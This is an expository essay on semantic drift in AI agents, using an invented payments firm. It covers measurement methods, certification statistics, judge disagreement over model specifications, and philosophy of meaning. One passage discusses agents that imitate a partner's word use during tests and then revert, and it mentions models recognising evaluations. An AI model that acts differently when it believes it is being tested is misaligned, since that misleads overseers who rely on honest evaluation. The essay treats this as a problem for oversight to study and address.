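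Kopteva's controls are still useful for anyone studying single words. Entropy measures how evenly word use is spread across a sample's vocabulary. In May, when the number of posts per sample varied, entropy correlated with sample size at 0.94. Raw entropy fell slightly from April to May, but it rose when Kopteva left out the six smallest samples. After Kopteva adjusted every sample to the same number of words, entropy clearly fell with or without those six. Several other apparent patterns failed their controls.

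Many Moltbook posts are templates, such as the blocks of code that agents repeat to create digital tokens. Removing these blocks from the word counts hardly affected Kopteva's result, and Lin and colleagues found that leaving out the forums with templated posts did not change their conclusions. Kopteva could not repeat the check for the embeddings because the program had stored only their averages. Keeping each message or its embedding would let a firm make such checks later.

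Templates could matter more at the payments firm. If an update makes Agent A replace "I think this payment is high-risk" with "RISK STATUS: HIGH-RISK", every usage embedding will move even if the agent still labels the same payments as high-risk. Plisiecki (2026), in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, warns that usage embeddings mix meaning with capital letters, punctuation and word frequency, and that measurements from small amounts of text are unstable. Models with these faults can still be excellent at predicting text, so a model's success at prediction does not show that it measures meaning well.

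The embedding model also represents "high-risk" according to how the term was usually used in its training text, and Agent A's messages don't update the model. Training new embeddings on the agents' own messages, as Lin and colleagues did, reduces this problem but requires far more text than one agent is likely to write.

In the worst case, an agent changes its rule for applying a label but keeps the same wording. Suppose Agent A writes "Status: high-risk" in January about a payment to a supplier whose bank details have just changed, and in June about a routine payment at 3 a.m. The two messages are identical, so a fixed model gives them identical embeddings and every measure here returns 0. The firm could discover the drift only by looking at the payments or by having the agent relabel January's payments.

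## Measuring drift by comparing judgements on the same cases

A firm can show an agent actual cases and ask whether a word applies, which can reveal a change in meaning that the agent's wording hides. The philosopher W. V. Quine described meaning in this way in 1960, by imagining a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and one of them says "Gavagai". The linguist tries the word in other situations and notes when speakers agree that it applies and when they object. Quine coined the term "stimulus meaning" for this pattern of assent and dissent, which is specific to one speaker at one date.

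Quine concludes that a sentence's meaning has changed for a speaker who assents to it in one situation and later dissents from it in exactly the same situation. This is a simple test for drift, but it can wrongly count a slip, such as the compliance officer's oversight about the bank details, as a change of meaning.

Verdicts also depend on what a speaker knows. Quine imagines a local fly that tends to appear near rabbits. People who recognise it will assent to "Gavagai" after a glimpse of movement in the grass, when the linguist would not yet say "rabbit". The difference comes from their knowledge of flies, but someone who saw only the verdicts could equally conclude that the two words have different meanings. Quine doubted that anyone could draw a sharp line between what people mean by a word and what they know about the things it describes. An office can reduce the problem by giving everyone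 the same file. Otherwise, two agents that follow the same rule may disagree about a payment because only one has seen the customer's history.

### From verdicts to a certified vocabulary

Schoenegger and colleagues turned Quine's idea into a procedure for deciding which words two agents can rely on when they work together:

1. Choose cases that both agents can see, and give each case a fixed identifier.
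2. For each word, ask both agents whether it applies to each case. They answer yes, no or neutral, and a public record that nobody can alter stores the answers.
3. Count the cases on which at least one agent answered yes or no (n), the cases on which both did (k), and the cases on which one answered yes and the other no (c).
4. Calculate the contradiction rate, c/k, and the coverage, k/n.
5. Calculate an upper bound on the true contradiction rate, in case the sample happened to contain unusually few contradictions.
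6. Certify the word if the bound is within a chosen limit and the coverage is above a chosen minimum.

The agents then use only certified words in decisions that require agreement, but they can still use other words when less is at stake. Anyone with access to the record can check the calculations.

Suppose two agents at the payments firm judge whether 120 invoices are "urgent". Both are neutral on 10 invoices, and only one reaches a decision on another 10. Both therefore decide on 100 of the 110 invoices that at least one agent decided, for a coverage of about 0.91. If the agents contradict each other on two of those 100, the contradiction rate is 2%.

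### How many cases are enough

A rate of 2% in a sample does not guarantee that the true rate, across all the invoices the agents might see, is below 5%. Schoenegger and colleagues use the Wilson upper bound to allow for this. If p is the observed rate, c/k, the bound is

u = [p + z²/(2k) + z√(p(1 − p)/k + z²/(4k²))] / (1 + z²/k),

where z sets the level of confidence and equals 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound. For two contradictions in 100 comparisons,

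u = (0.0200 + 0.0135 + 0.0267) / 1.0271 ≈ 0.059.

"Urgent" therefore fails a 5% limit, even though the agents contradicted each other only 2% of the time. With no contradictions, the formula simplifies to z²/(k + z²), which falls below 0.05 at 52 comparisons. One contradiction raises the number needed to 87, and two raise it to 118.

The minimum coverage matters because the contradiction rate ignores cases on which either agent is neutral. Schoenegger and colleagues set the minimum at 0.10 in their simulations. At that level, a word could pass even if one agent was neutral on 468 of 520 cases, as long as the two agreed on the other 52.

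The bound is also only approximate. Suppose two agents contradict each other on just over 5% of all cases, so the word ought to fail. The chance that 52 random cases contain no contradictions is about 0.95⁵², or 6.9%, so the word would pass more often than the intended 5% of the time. Liu and Kott (2009), in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, found that one-sided Wilson bounds are systematically biased. At low rates the bias is mostly towards caution, but the confidence level still drops below the intended one at some points. The Clopper–Pearson method, which uses exact probabilities, always achieves at least the intended confidence level with simple random samples. It would require 59 comparisons without a contradiction, only seven more than the Wilson method.

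Even an exact bound would not ensure that 95% of certified words are within the limit, although Schoenegger and colleagues state their guarantee in those terms. Suppose a firm tests 100 words and the agents' true contradiction rate is just over the limit for every one. About five words would pass by luck, and all five would be over the limit. The 95% is how often the test rejects a bad word, and the share of certified words that are good also depends on how many bad words the firm tested.

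### Results from simulated agents and real models

Schoenegger and colleagues first simulated two agents with six colour words. Each run used 400 events for certification and 600 to check the result, with a 5% limit on contradictions. To imitate the variability of real models, they made 5% of verdicts neutral at random and reversed 1% of the rest.

| How the agents' rules compare | Disagreement using all words | Disagreement using certified words | Words certified, out of 6 |
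|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| Different for some words | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| Chosen at random for each agent | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

The restriction kept disagreement at about 2% however different the agents were, but it reduced the vocabulary they could use. In 95 of the 100 runs with random rules, no words passed, so the 1.8% disagreement must come from the other five. An empty list correctly indicates that the agents should not rely on each other's words, but it also leaves them with no words for joint decisions.

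In the first row, agents with identical rules contradicted each other only through random noise. The rate was well below the limit, so all six words should have passed, but on average more than two failed. The sample size can explain this. With a true rate of 2% and 100 comparisons, a word passes only if the sample contains at most one contradiction, which happens about 40% of the time. With 400 comparisons, it would pass about 94% of the time. A failed test therefore does not show that two agents mean different things by a word, and Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that rarely used words may fail for lack of data.

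To study drift, the researchers ran the simulation for 50 rounds and changed one agent's rule in round 10. When the agents kept using the old list of certified words, average disagreement rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. This was still below the 5% limit for a single word, so a firm that tracked only the average might have missed the problem. Retesting each word on fresh cases identified the one that had drifted. Removing it brought disagreement back to about 2% and shortened the average list from 4.4 words to 3.5.

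The agents can also try to recover a lost word by renegotiating its meaning. The agent that has given more yes-or-no verdicts on the word keeps its rule, the other adopts it, and both retake the test. In the simulation this brought the list back up to 4.0 words. But the agent that has given more verdicts does not necessarily have the right rule. Agent A screens every payment at the firm, so its drifted sense of "high-risk" would probably prevail over the officer's original one. Schoenegger and colleagues call renegotiation a sketch and expect real systems to need something more sophisticated.

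They then tested the method on two versions of a small open model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters. They trained each version on 150 content moderation examples, with different proportions of the labels so that the two would disagree. The six words were "harmful", "misleading", "sensitive", "spam", "benign" and "escalate". With 120 test cases and a limit of 6%, only "benign" and "sensitive" passed. On 50 new cases, disagreement was 5.3% with all six words and 2.6% with those two.

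The test shows that the procedure can run on real language models, but it is too small to confirm the guarantee. Two words and 50 cases allow at most 100 comparisons, so a rate of 2.6% is at most two or three contradictions. Even with all 100 comparisons, the Wilson upper bound on that rate would be about 6.7%, above the limit. The improvement also came from dropping four words, including "harmful", "spam" and "escalate", which moderators need for most of their job.

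### Agents that drift together

Retesting this way compares the agents only with each other, so it misses any drift they share. *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a physical version of the problem, in which two agents estimate when a hand-off will happen. If both estimates shift by the same amount, the agents still agree perfectly, but both can miss the hand-off.

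Shared drift is a particular risk for agents that run on the same model, since an update may change them all at once. The public record partly solves this problem because it contains each agent's earlier verdicts. A firm can show January's invoices to an agent again in June and compare its new answers with its old ones. The firm also needs fresh cases, because old ones gradually stop resembling current work. To find out whether agents still agree with people, the firm has to include people in the test, and the officer could do this by taking the place of one agent.

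### Combinations of words, and agents that know they are being tested

Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that two agents might pass the test for "high" and the test for "risk" and still disagree about "high-risk". A firm could avoid this by testing the compound as its own word. The guarantee also covers only one certified word at a time, but many decisions depend on several. If a decision uses five words, each with an independent 5% chance of a contradiction, the agents will contradict each other on at least one of them about 23% of the time.

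Similar errors can accumulate across agents. Suppose three agents always answer yes or no. If Agents C and D disagree on 5% of cases, and so do Agents D and E, then C and E could disagree on up to 10%. The researchers reply that larger groups need more tests but probably not a different procedure. Ten agents would have 45 pairs to test.

Supporters of this method say it can also handle words whose meaning depends on the setting, such as "sensitive" in medicine and in politics. If both agents adjust to the setting in the same way, their judgements will agree on cases from both fields. If only one adjusts, their judgements will differ and the word will fail the test, as it should. This works only if the test includes enough cases from each setting.

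The procedure also assumes agents answer honestly. An agent could imitate its partner's use of a word during the test and go back to its own use afterwards. Schoenegger and colleagues argue that this is probably beyond current systems, because the agent would have to recognise the test, anticipate the consequences of its answers, deceive consistently and then coordinate a return to its real meaning. They suggest random test times and hidden test cases as safeguards for more capable agents.

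This reply is weaker than it looks, because GPT-5 has sometimes recognised evaluations, and later checkpoints of o3 reasoned more about graders. Even without a plan to deceive, an agent that is more careful when a request resembles a test will give verdicts that don't represent its everyday use of a term. Hidden checks on ordinary work would help whether or not the agent means to deceive, because it would have no sign that anyone was comparing its answers.

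### Correcting for agreement by chance

Two people who use a label rarely will agree on most cases even if they never apply it to the same ones. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If P is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and E is the share on which they would agree if each gave out the same number of labels at random, then

kappa = (P − E) / (1 − E).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In each of the following invented results, the officer and an agent agree on 90 of 100 payments.

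| Situation | Both say "high-risk" | Only the officer does | Only the agent does | Neither does | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each labels half the payments | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 50% | 0.80 |
| Each labels a tenth | 5 | 5 | 5 | 85 | 82% | 0.44 |
| The agent never uses the label | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 90% | 0 |

In the second row, for example, the two would by chance both label 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of payments high-risk and 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% not high-risk, so they would agree on 82%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.44.

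The last row shows a gap in the certification procedure. Suppose the officer considers 8 of 400 payments high-risk and an agent answers no to all 400. The contradiction rate is 2%, its upper bound is about 3.5%, and the coverage is 100%. "High-risk" would pass a 5% limit even though the agent missed every high-risk payment. A firm could prevent this by also requiring a minimum kappa, or by including more cases that the officer would label high-risk.

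Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how common the label is. The first two rows have the same number of disagreements but very different kappa values. If the firm compared January's payments with June's, kappa could fall simply because high-risk payments had become rarer. Using the same payments in both months avoids this. The firm should also measure how well two officers agree, since an agent is unlikely to match people more closely than they match each other.

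### What "likely" means to people and models

Yes-or-no verdicts work well for labels such as "urgent", but for a word such as "likely", researchers can ask what probability it stands for. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) lists the results of a survey in which the median answer was 70% for "likely", with a spread of about 11 points, and 10% for "improbable", with a spread of 17.5 points. Because people's answers vary, there is no single correct number for a model to match.

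In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions of probability. They repeated each question 10 times and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people did, and they matched people closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

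The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. But the human average is misleading, because earlier research found that people split into two groups, one taking "possible" to mean a chance near zero and the other a chance near 50%. The models' average is close to the second group's reading, so a model and a person from that group might understand each other well, but a model and a person from the first group would consistently differ on what the word means.

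Models also gave somewhat higher numbers than people for both "likely" and "unlikely". The difference seemed about two points larger for negative words, though Petridis and colleagues consider this only suggestive. They warn that if a model writes that side effects are "unlikely", a patient may imagine a smaller chance than the model meant.

This warning depends on models choosing words by the same scale they use to interpret them. To test this, the researchers gave a model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then separately asked what number that word stood for. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by only 4.5 points on average. Llama 3, a much smaller and older model with 8 billion parameters, missed by 27.7, which is worse than the 25 points it would average by always answering 50. The warning is therefore more convincing for the larger models. Asking models to explain their numbers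 tended to make each one more self-consistent but increased the differences between them.

The human averages come from decades-old studies, and Petridis and colleagues acknowledge that people's use of these words may have changed since then. Some of the apparent gap between people and models could therefore be drift among people. Measuring people and models in the same year would rule this out.

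Asking about a word on its own also avoids the problem of Quine's fly. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) tested ten models on uncertainty expressions within statements. Larger models such as GPT-4 gave numbers similar to people's, but prior knowledge about a statement influenced the models' answers much more than it influenced people's. A model might therefore give "likely" a higher number in a statement it treats as true than in one it treats as doubtful. If its answers changed after an update, the cause might be a change in its knowledge about the statements rather than in the meaning it gives "likely".

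Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, report a much larger gap between people's and GPT-4o's scores for "very likely", but the two scores measure different things. The human score of 0.853 comes from people's ratings of the phrase. For GPT-4o's score of 0.355, the researchers had the model express its uncertainty as it answered science questions, then calculated the scores for its phrases that best predicted whether its answers were right.

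The model's score for a phrase therefore reflects how often its answers are right when it uses that phrase. A forecaster who means an 85% chance by "very likely" but is badly overconfident might be right only 35% of the time when using it. The scores are also hard to take literally. "Likely" received exactly 0, which would mean that GPT-4o was always wrong when it used the word. Duan and colleagues' method can help a reader decide how far to trust a phrase, but it gives weak evidence of what the model means by it.

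### One principle, several readings

Disagreement over words matters more when the words appear in rules. A model specification, sometimes called a constitution, sets out how a developer's models should behave. Models help enforce it by judging whether other models' responses comply, so differences in how they interpret a principle can affect later training.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice. They collected responses from five OpenAI models, then gave three judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's full specification and asked whether the responses complied with it. Newer models have since replaced all three judges.

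Claude flagged 48.1% of 5,000 responses as breaking the specification or as unclear, compared with 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini. These rates can be used to calculate kappa for each pair of models.

| Judges | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.5% | 50.6% | 0.34 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 50.5% | 0.44 |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 53.9% | 0.50 |

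Zhang and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, of 0.42 for all three judges together. The judges agreed more often than chance would explain, but far from reliably. The requests were deliberately difficult, so agreement on everyday requests would probably be higher.

The researchers read the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations, not from oversights. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model provided it. The judge o3 accepted the response because it contained no false statements, but Claude objected that leaving out well-established theories violated the requirement of factual accuracy. In another case, o3 treated a simplified example of how banks assess loans as financial advice that needed a disclaimer, but Claude did not.

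Some disagreements are less about what words mean than about which principle should take priority. One user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and a model declined. Gemini approved of the refusal, citing a principle that allows a model to push back when a request runs against the user's interests. Claude instead relied on an exception that lets users have their own material transformed. A glossary would not settle this kind of disagreement, because two judges could understand every word of the specification in the same way and still disagree.

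Interpretations also commonly differ with other documents and judges. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) cites research in which interpreters of the same constitution agreed only 73% of the time. Those researchers concluded that principles can be evaluated only together with whoever applies them.

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) examined which rules produce the most disagreement. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models and asked five open models whether real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about showing "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in more than 85%.

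These figures look worse than the results with three judges, but one dissent among five is enough to break a consensus. If each judge independently departed from the usual verdict 13% of the time, the five would fail to reach a consensus in about half of conversations, even though any two would agree 77% of the time.

He and colleagues then gave all the judges the same instruction about how to interpret a rule. They took 12 such instructions from legal practice, including one to read the rule narrowly, by its text, and another to read it broadly, by its purpose. Without an instruction, all five models leaned towards broad readings on average, some more strongly than others. On the five most disputed rules, the judges usually disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no instruction. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about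 the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit. The effect may be smaller for the other 51 rules, where there was less disagreement to remove.

All of these studies compare judges at one point in time, so they show existing mismatches between judges but not drift. Researchers could measure drift by giving the same conversations to each new version of a judge. If one version passed the home-school curriculum and the next failed it, the judge's explanations would help show whether its idea of factual accuracy had changed or only the weight it gave to the parent's wishes.

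## Why context makes drift hard to identify

When an agent changes its verdict on whether a word applies to a case, it may have changed its rule for the word or its beliefs about the case, or the context may have changed. An observer usually sees only the verdict. Which cases a word applies to normally depends on the situation, purpose or surrounding text (context-dependence), so changed verdicts alone are weak evidence of drift.

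### Three ways to get from 10% to 25%

Suppose the invented payments firm has a help desk, where Agent F labels some customers' tickets "urgent". In January its rule is that a ticket is urgent if the customer will lose money while it waits its turn. Staff clear the queue every four hours, and Agent F labels 10% of tickets. In June it labels 25%. Any of these histories would explain the rise:

- Worse tickets: a fault in the payment system means that 25% of customers would now lose money within four hours.
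- A new purpose: staff now use the label to choose which tickets to answer before they go home, and the rest wait a day. The tickets are like January's, but 25% of customers would lose money within a day.
- A new rule: the tickets and the four-hour queue are the same, but since an update Agent F also labels a ticket urgent if the customer sounds angry.

Only the history in which the rule changed involves semantic drift. To find out which history is correct, the firm can give June's Agent F the January tickets twice, once with a description of how the desk worked in January and once with a description of how it works in June.

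| What happened | January's tickets, desk as in January | January's tickets, desk as in June |
|---|---|---|
| Worse tickets | 10% | 10% |
| A new purpose | 10% | 25% |
| A new rule | 25% | 25% |

The firm should also compare the labels ticket by ticket. If Agent F started labelling tickets from angry customers and stopped labelling those from calm ones, the share of labelled tickets could stay at 10% even though the rule had changed.

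A change of belief can still look like a change of rule. Suppose Agent F has learned that a certain error message usually means a payment is about to fail. It would then label many of January's tickets differently, even though its rule had not changed. The firm could prevent this by stating in each ticket whether the customer will lose money, but those tickets would be easier to judge than the ones Agent F normally handles. The problem is worse with human staff, because they may remember how January's tickets turned out.

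### Standards that move during a conversation

This test needs a description of January's context, and people rarely write all of that down. *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (Lewis, 1979) compares a conversation to a baseball game, where the score determines what counts as correct play. A conversation also has a kind of score, which includes what the speakers take for granted, what they are paying most attention to, and how precise they are being. Whether a sentence is acceptable depends on the score when someone says it.

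A conversational score tends to adjust to what people do, unlike a baseball score. If a batter walks to first base after three balls, he has broken the rules, and the count stays at three balls. But if someone says something that would be acceptable only under a different conversational score, and nobody objects, the score usually changes to make it acceptable. Lewis calls this accommodation. In one of his examples, "the cat" first means Bruce, a cat dashing around the room. After several sentences about Albert, a cat in New Zealand, it means Albert. If Lewis then warns a visitor that the cat is about to pounce, it means Bruce again, because Albert is too far away.

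Standards of precision also change with what people say. "France is hexagonal" is true enough for many conversations. It is acceptable after someone says that Italy is boot-shaped and nobody objects, but not after someone denies that Italy is boot-shaped and points out the differences, because the denial raises the standards. The philosopher Peter Unger argued that hardly anything is flat, because one can nearly always find something flatter. Lewis replies that Unger has raised the standards, and that a pavement somebody called flat was still flat by the standards in force at the time.

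At the help desk, a manager might say in a meeting that a late invoice isn't urgent but an empty bank account is. Everyone might then use "urgent" more strictly for the rest of the meeting without having adopted a new rule. Asking again in a new conversation would help show whether the change was temporary. But the answer may not fully return to the earlier standard, because Lewis observes that standards rise more easily than they fall, though he admits he doesn't know why. If Agent F kept the manager's remark in its memory and applied the strict standard to every later ticket, the temporary change would have become drift.

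The speaker's authority also matters. In another of Lewis's examples, one person controls what another may do, and can make an action forbidden just by calling it forbidden. When the manager tells Agent F that a ticket isn't urgent, the manager could be correcting a mistake under the old rule or announcing a new rule, and a transcript might not show which.

### Fixed cases and new ones

A fixed set of test cases removes one source of confusion, since the tickets in it cannot get worse, but it gradually stops representing current work. Suppose the firm keeps 200 tickets from January and checks every month whether Agent F and the manager agree on them. In April the firm introduces instant transfers, which customers cannot reverse, and by June these account for 30% of tickets. If the two agree on 98% of the older kinds of ticket and 60% of the new kind, the test still gives 98%, but their agreement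 on current tickets is 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 60%, or about 87%.

Adding instant transfers to the test would reveal the disagreement but not its cause. Nobody labelled such a ticket in January, so there is no earlier label to compare with. The two may have had different rules all along, or one of them may have drifted. The January rule may also not have covered these tickets.

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this last possibility "open texture" in 1945. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) explain in *Open Texture and Analyticity* that a word has open texture if there could be a case that neither its established use nor the facts would settle. Waismann imagines a cat that grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead, which could be called either a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. A more realistic example is "mother". One woman can now provide the egg, another carry the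 pregnancy and a third raise the child, and the older use of the word does not determine which of them is the "real" mother.

Waismann distinguishes open texture from vagueness. A more exact rule can reduce vagueness. For example, people could agree to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. Open texture remains because people do not know what new cases will turn up, so they cannot close every gap in advance. When a new case turns up, they can decide it either way, give the word two senses, or invent new terms such as "gestational mother". Two groups that decide differently will then disagree, although neither has departed from the earlier rule.

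Hanoch Ben-Yami objects that Waismann does not adequately separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The meaning of "cat" may not determine whether the strange animal is a cat, or nobody may know enough about the animal yet to tell. Investigating the animal further could settle only the second doubt. The manager and Agent F may disagree about an instant transfer because the rule doesn't cover such transfers, or because one of them doesn't know that customers can't reverse them.

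### Why a better definition does not settle every case

A firm might try to avoid all this by writing a more careful rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes a well-known difficulty, which Saul Kripke developed in 1982 from the work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", which gives the same answers as addition for numbers below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum you have done before fits both rules, but if the sceptic is right, you should now answer 5 to keep using the word as you did.

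If you say you learned a general method, such as counting two piles together, the sceptic can ask what you meant by "counting", because your past counting also fits more than one rule. *Meaning and Rule-Following* gives an example with an ordinary noun. If you have applied "bos" to every cow you have met and to nothing else, but have never met a purple cow, your past use does not determine whether "bos" means "cow" or "cow that isn't purple".

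The firm's definition of "urgent" has the same weakness. It leaves unclear whether a customer "loses money" by missing a $3 discount, or by getting a refund a day late and losing a few cents of interest. The firm can define "lose money", but that definition will contain other words that need interpreting, so two users can accept the same glossary entry and still apply it differently.

Kripke's puzzle is about more than missing evidence. The sceptic grants you a perfect memory and access to every fact about your mind and behaviour, then argues that none of these facts makes it true that you meant "plus". Kripke calls the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable", and looks for a way to keep talking about meaning without relying on such facts.

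Others reply that what you meant depends on how you are disposed to answer, including answers you have not yet given. Schoenegger and colleagues come close to this view when they define meaning for AI agents by patterns of assent and dissent. Kripke objects that people have no disposition to add numbers too large for them to handle. A disposition also describes what someone will do, which may differ from what they should do. Someone who regularly forgets to carry a digit is making mistakes in addition rather than correctly performing some other operation.

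Engineers can learn what a program will do by testing it on thousands of cases and examining its workings. But to call an output a mistake, they also need to know what the program was supposed to do.

In practice, a firm only has to distinguish between the rules that someone might plausibly be following. It can test cases where those rules give different answers, such as a purple cow for "bos" or a routine payment at 3 a.m. for "high-risk". Shapiro and Roberts similarly distinguish precision from clarity. A precise word has a settled extension in every conceivable situation, while a clear word is settled well enough in the situations where people use it. They argue that communication requires only clarity, which a firm can test.

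### What would count as a change of meaning

Even a complete record of how people used a word might not show whether its meaning had changed. Waismann asks whether "time" changed its meaning when people first learned to measure it, and concludes that the notion of "the same meaning" is too blurred for us to answer. Similarly, before Einstein's work in 1905, physicists treated two events as either simultaneous or not, but they now say it depends on the observer's frame of reference. They might have changed the meaning of "simultaneous" or discovered something about simultaneity, and their writings fit both descriptions.

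Semantic externalists hold that the meaning of some words depends partly on things outside the speaker's mind. *The Externalist Challenge to Conceptual Engineering* (Koch 2018) summarises three versions of this view. Hilary Putnam emphasises the world itself, so that "water" referred to H2O before anyone knew any chemistry. Tyler Burge emphasises experts, to whom other speakers defer. Saul Kripke emphasises history, in which someone first names a thing and later speakers pass the name on. Internalists hold that meaning depends entirely on the speaker's mental states. On use-based views, meaning depends on how speakers use a word, so a lasting change in use changes the meaning.

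Suppose the payments firm's staff defer to the compliance officer about what "high-risk" means. Burge's view implies that in June Agent A is misapplying a word whose meaning has not changed, while a use-based view implies that Agent A's word has acquired a new meaning. Either way the agent has drifted, because drift is a change in how it applies the word. But if Agent A reports in June that a routine 3 a.m. payment is high-risk, the report is false on Burge's view and may be true on the use-based view, in the agent's new sense of the word.

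Externalism also allows meaning to change while use seems to stay the same. Koch adapts an example of Putnam's in which a distant planet has lakes of a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. In 1750, a traveller named Mary lands there and calls the liquid "water". According to Koch, she is wrong, because her word still refers to the liquid on Earth. Mary and other settlers then spend their lives there, drinking the liquid and calling it "water". Koch argues that by Mary's old age, the word refers to the local liquid and she is right. Mary notices no change, and a record of what she called "water" would not show one.

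### Whether anyone controls a meaning

If meaning depends on history and on the world, people may have little power to change it deliberately or keep it fixed, as Herman Cappelen argued in *Fixing Language* (2018). On his view, all the speakers of a language could want a word to apply to something, believe that it does, and use it that way, yet still be wrong. His later reply to critics, *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control*, gives three reasons for doubting that we have control. Nobody can change the past events that helped fix a word's meaning. Any one person makes very few of the billions of remarks that make up a common word's pattern of use. And even with a full record of those facts, nobody knows how they combine to produce a meaning.

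Cappelen nevertheless thinks people should keep trying to improve their concepts. Koch objects that there is little point in trying without a realistic chance of success, but thinks there is such a chance because control can be gradual or shared. People can change their weight over months but not with a single action, and voters control an election together but not individually. Koch argues that communities have "collective long-range control" over meanings, as humanity has over its carbon emissions, because enough people acting over a long enough time can probably bring about a change. Mary's example partly supports this, since the settlers changed what "water" referred to by using it for decades. But they did so by accident, so the example is weaker evidence that a group can give a word the meaning it wants.

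Laura and François Schroeter raise a different objection. They argue that any one of our assumptions about what a word refers to could be wrong, but it does not follow that all of them could be wrong at once. Cappelen replies that the argument against control does not depend on such widespread ignorance. He even thinks we know exactly what our words refer to, in the sense that we know "salmon" refers to salmon. That knowledge does not help with a doubtful case. For example, an agent given only the rule that "urgent" applies to urgent tickets could not work out which tickets to label urgent.

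The meaning of a firm's internal label is easier to control than that of an ordinary English word. A few people and agents use the label, they can all read the same notice, and the firm can record every use. Cappelen's point about billions of remarks barely applies there. It applies more if the agents learned the word from ordinary English and fall back on that sense when the firm's instructions don't cover a case.

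In *Conceptual Revision in Action*, Landes and Reuter (2025) tested whether a short text can change how people use a word. They had 730 people read an explanation of why Pluto is not a planet or why birds are dinosaurs. Of these, 560 took what looked like an unrelated survey about 2 to 72 hours later. A comparison group that had read nothing also took the survey. Its questions asked people to finish a sentence such as "Pluto is …", list three characteristics, or sort items into categories.

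The explanations of "planet" made people less likely to treat Pluto as one on all three measures. Readers of the "dinosaur" explanations more often sorted a seagull as a dinosaur, but in the other two tasks they were about as likely as the comparison group to describe dinosaurs as extinct. Because the wording of a test is also part of the context, a researcher who used only the sorting task would have concluded that both words had changed, while one who used only the open-ended questions would have found a change only in "planet".

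The study is good evidence that people's use of some words can change after a few minutes of reading. It is weaker evidence of lasting change, since half the follow-up answers came within about five hours. Many people had also already heard about Pluto. In a later survey, 49% agreed that Pluto is technically not a planet, while only 16% agreed that eagles are technically dinosaurs. An externalist could accept all the results but deny that either word's meaning changed in the experiment. Landes and Reuter adopt an internalist approach, partly because it makes concepts easier to test.

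### How a language model reads a word in context

A language model calculates its reading of a word from the surrounding text each time the word appears. It first converts each token into a list of numbers that is the same in every context. The lists then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, a process called attention updates a token's list with information from other tokens, giving more weight to those the model has learned to treat as relevant.

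In a much simplified example, each list has two numbers, one for danger to money and one for a customer's impatience. "Urgent" starts at (0.5, 0.5), "fraud" is (1, 0) and "waiting" is (0, 1). If attention gives 60% of the weight to "urgent" and 40% to its neighbour, "urgent" becomes (0.7, 0.3) near "fraud" and (0.3, 0.7) near "waiting", although the model has learned nothing new between the two sentences. Real models use far longer lists, transform them before mixing them, and repeat the process many times. In most chatbots, the model draws only on earlier text when it represents a word, so an instruction can affect only the words that come after it.

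In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) studied this process with artificial words. They trained small GPT-2 models, an old design, on recipes or children's stories in which they had merged pairs of words. Some pairs were unrelated, such as "marmalade" and "structure", which became "structalade". Others belonged to the same category, such as "mango" and "papaya", which became "papango".

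Regneri and colleagues then compared sentences such as "This is another structalade, like the other one" with versions that ended in "the other marmalade". Adding "marmalade" moved the model's middle layers closer to their state for a sentence about marmalade alone. Adding "mango" to sentences with merged words like "papango" barely moved them. They conclude that the models choose between unrelated senses but leave broad category words unspecified.

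If this is right, a model may treat a broad label such as "urgent" as general even when the context points to a narrower use. But the evidence is limited. The researchers measured the model's state at the end of the sentence, after it had read "marmalade", so some of the movement may reflect that extra word rather than a new reading of "structalade". The words for fruit were also similar from the start, as Regneri and colleagues acknowledge, so there was less room for movement.

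A model's verdicts can also change with context even when the model stays the same. This happened when He and colleagues varied the instructions for reading a rule, and when Xie and Alanwar shuffled items into new batches.

A firm can use this dependence to its advantage, because it can reproduce a model's context far more exactly than a person's. If it has saved January's version of the model and January's instructions, it can test every combination on the same tickets. These results are invented:

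| | January's instructions | June's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| January's model | 10% urgent | 22% urgent |
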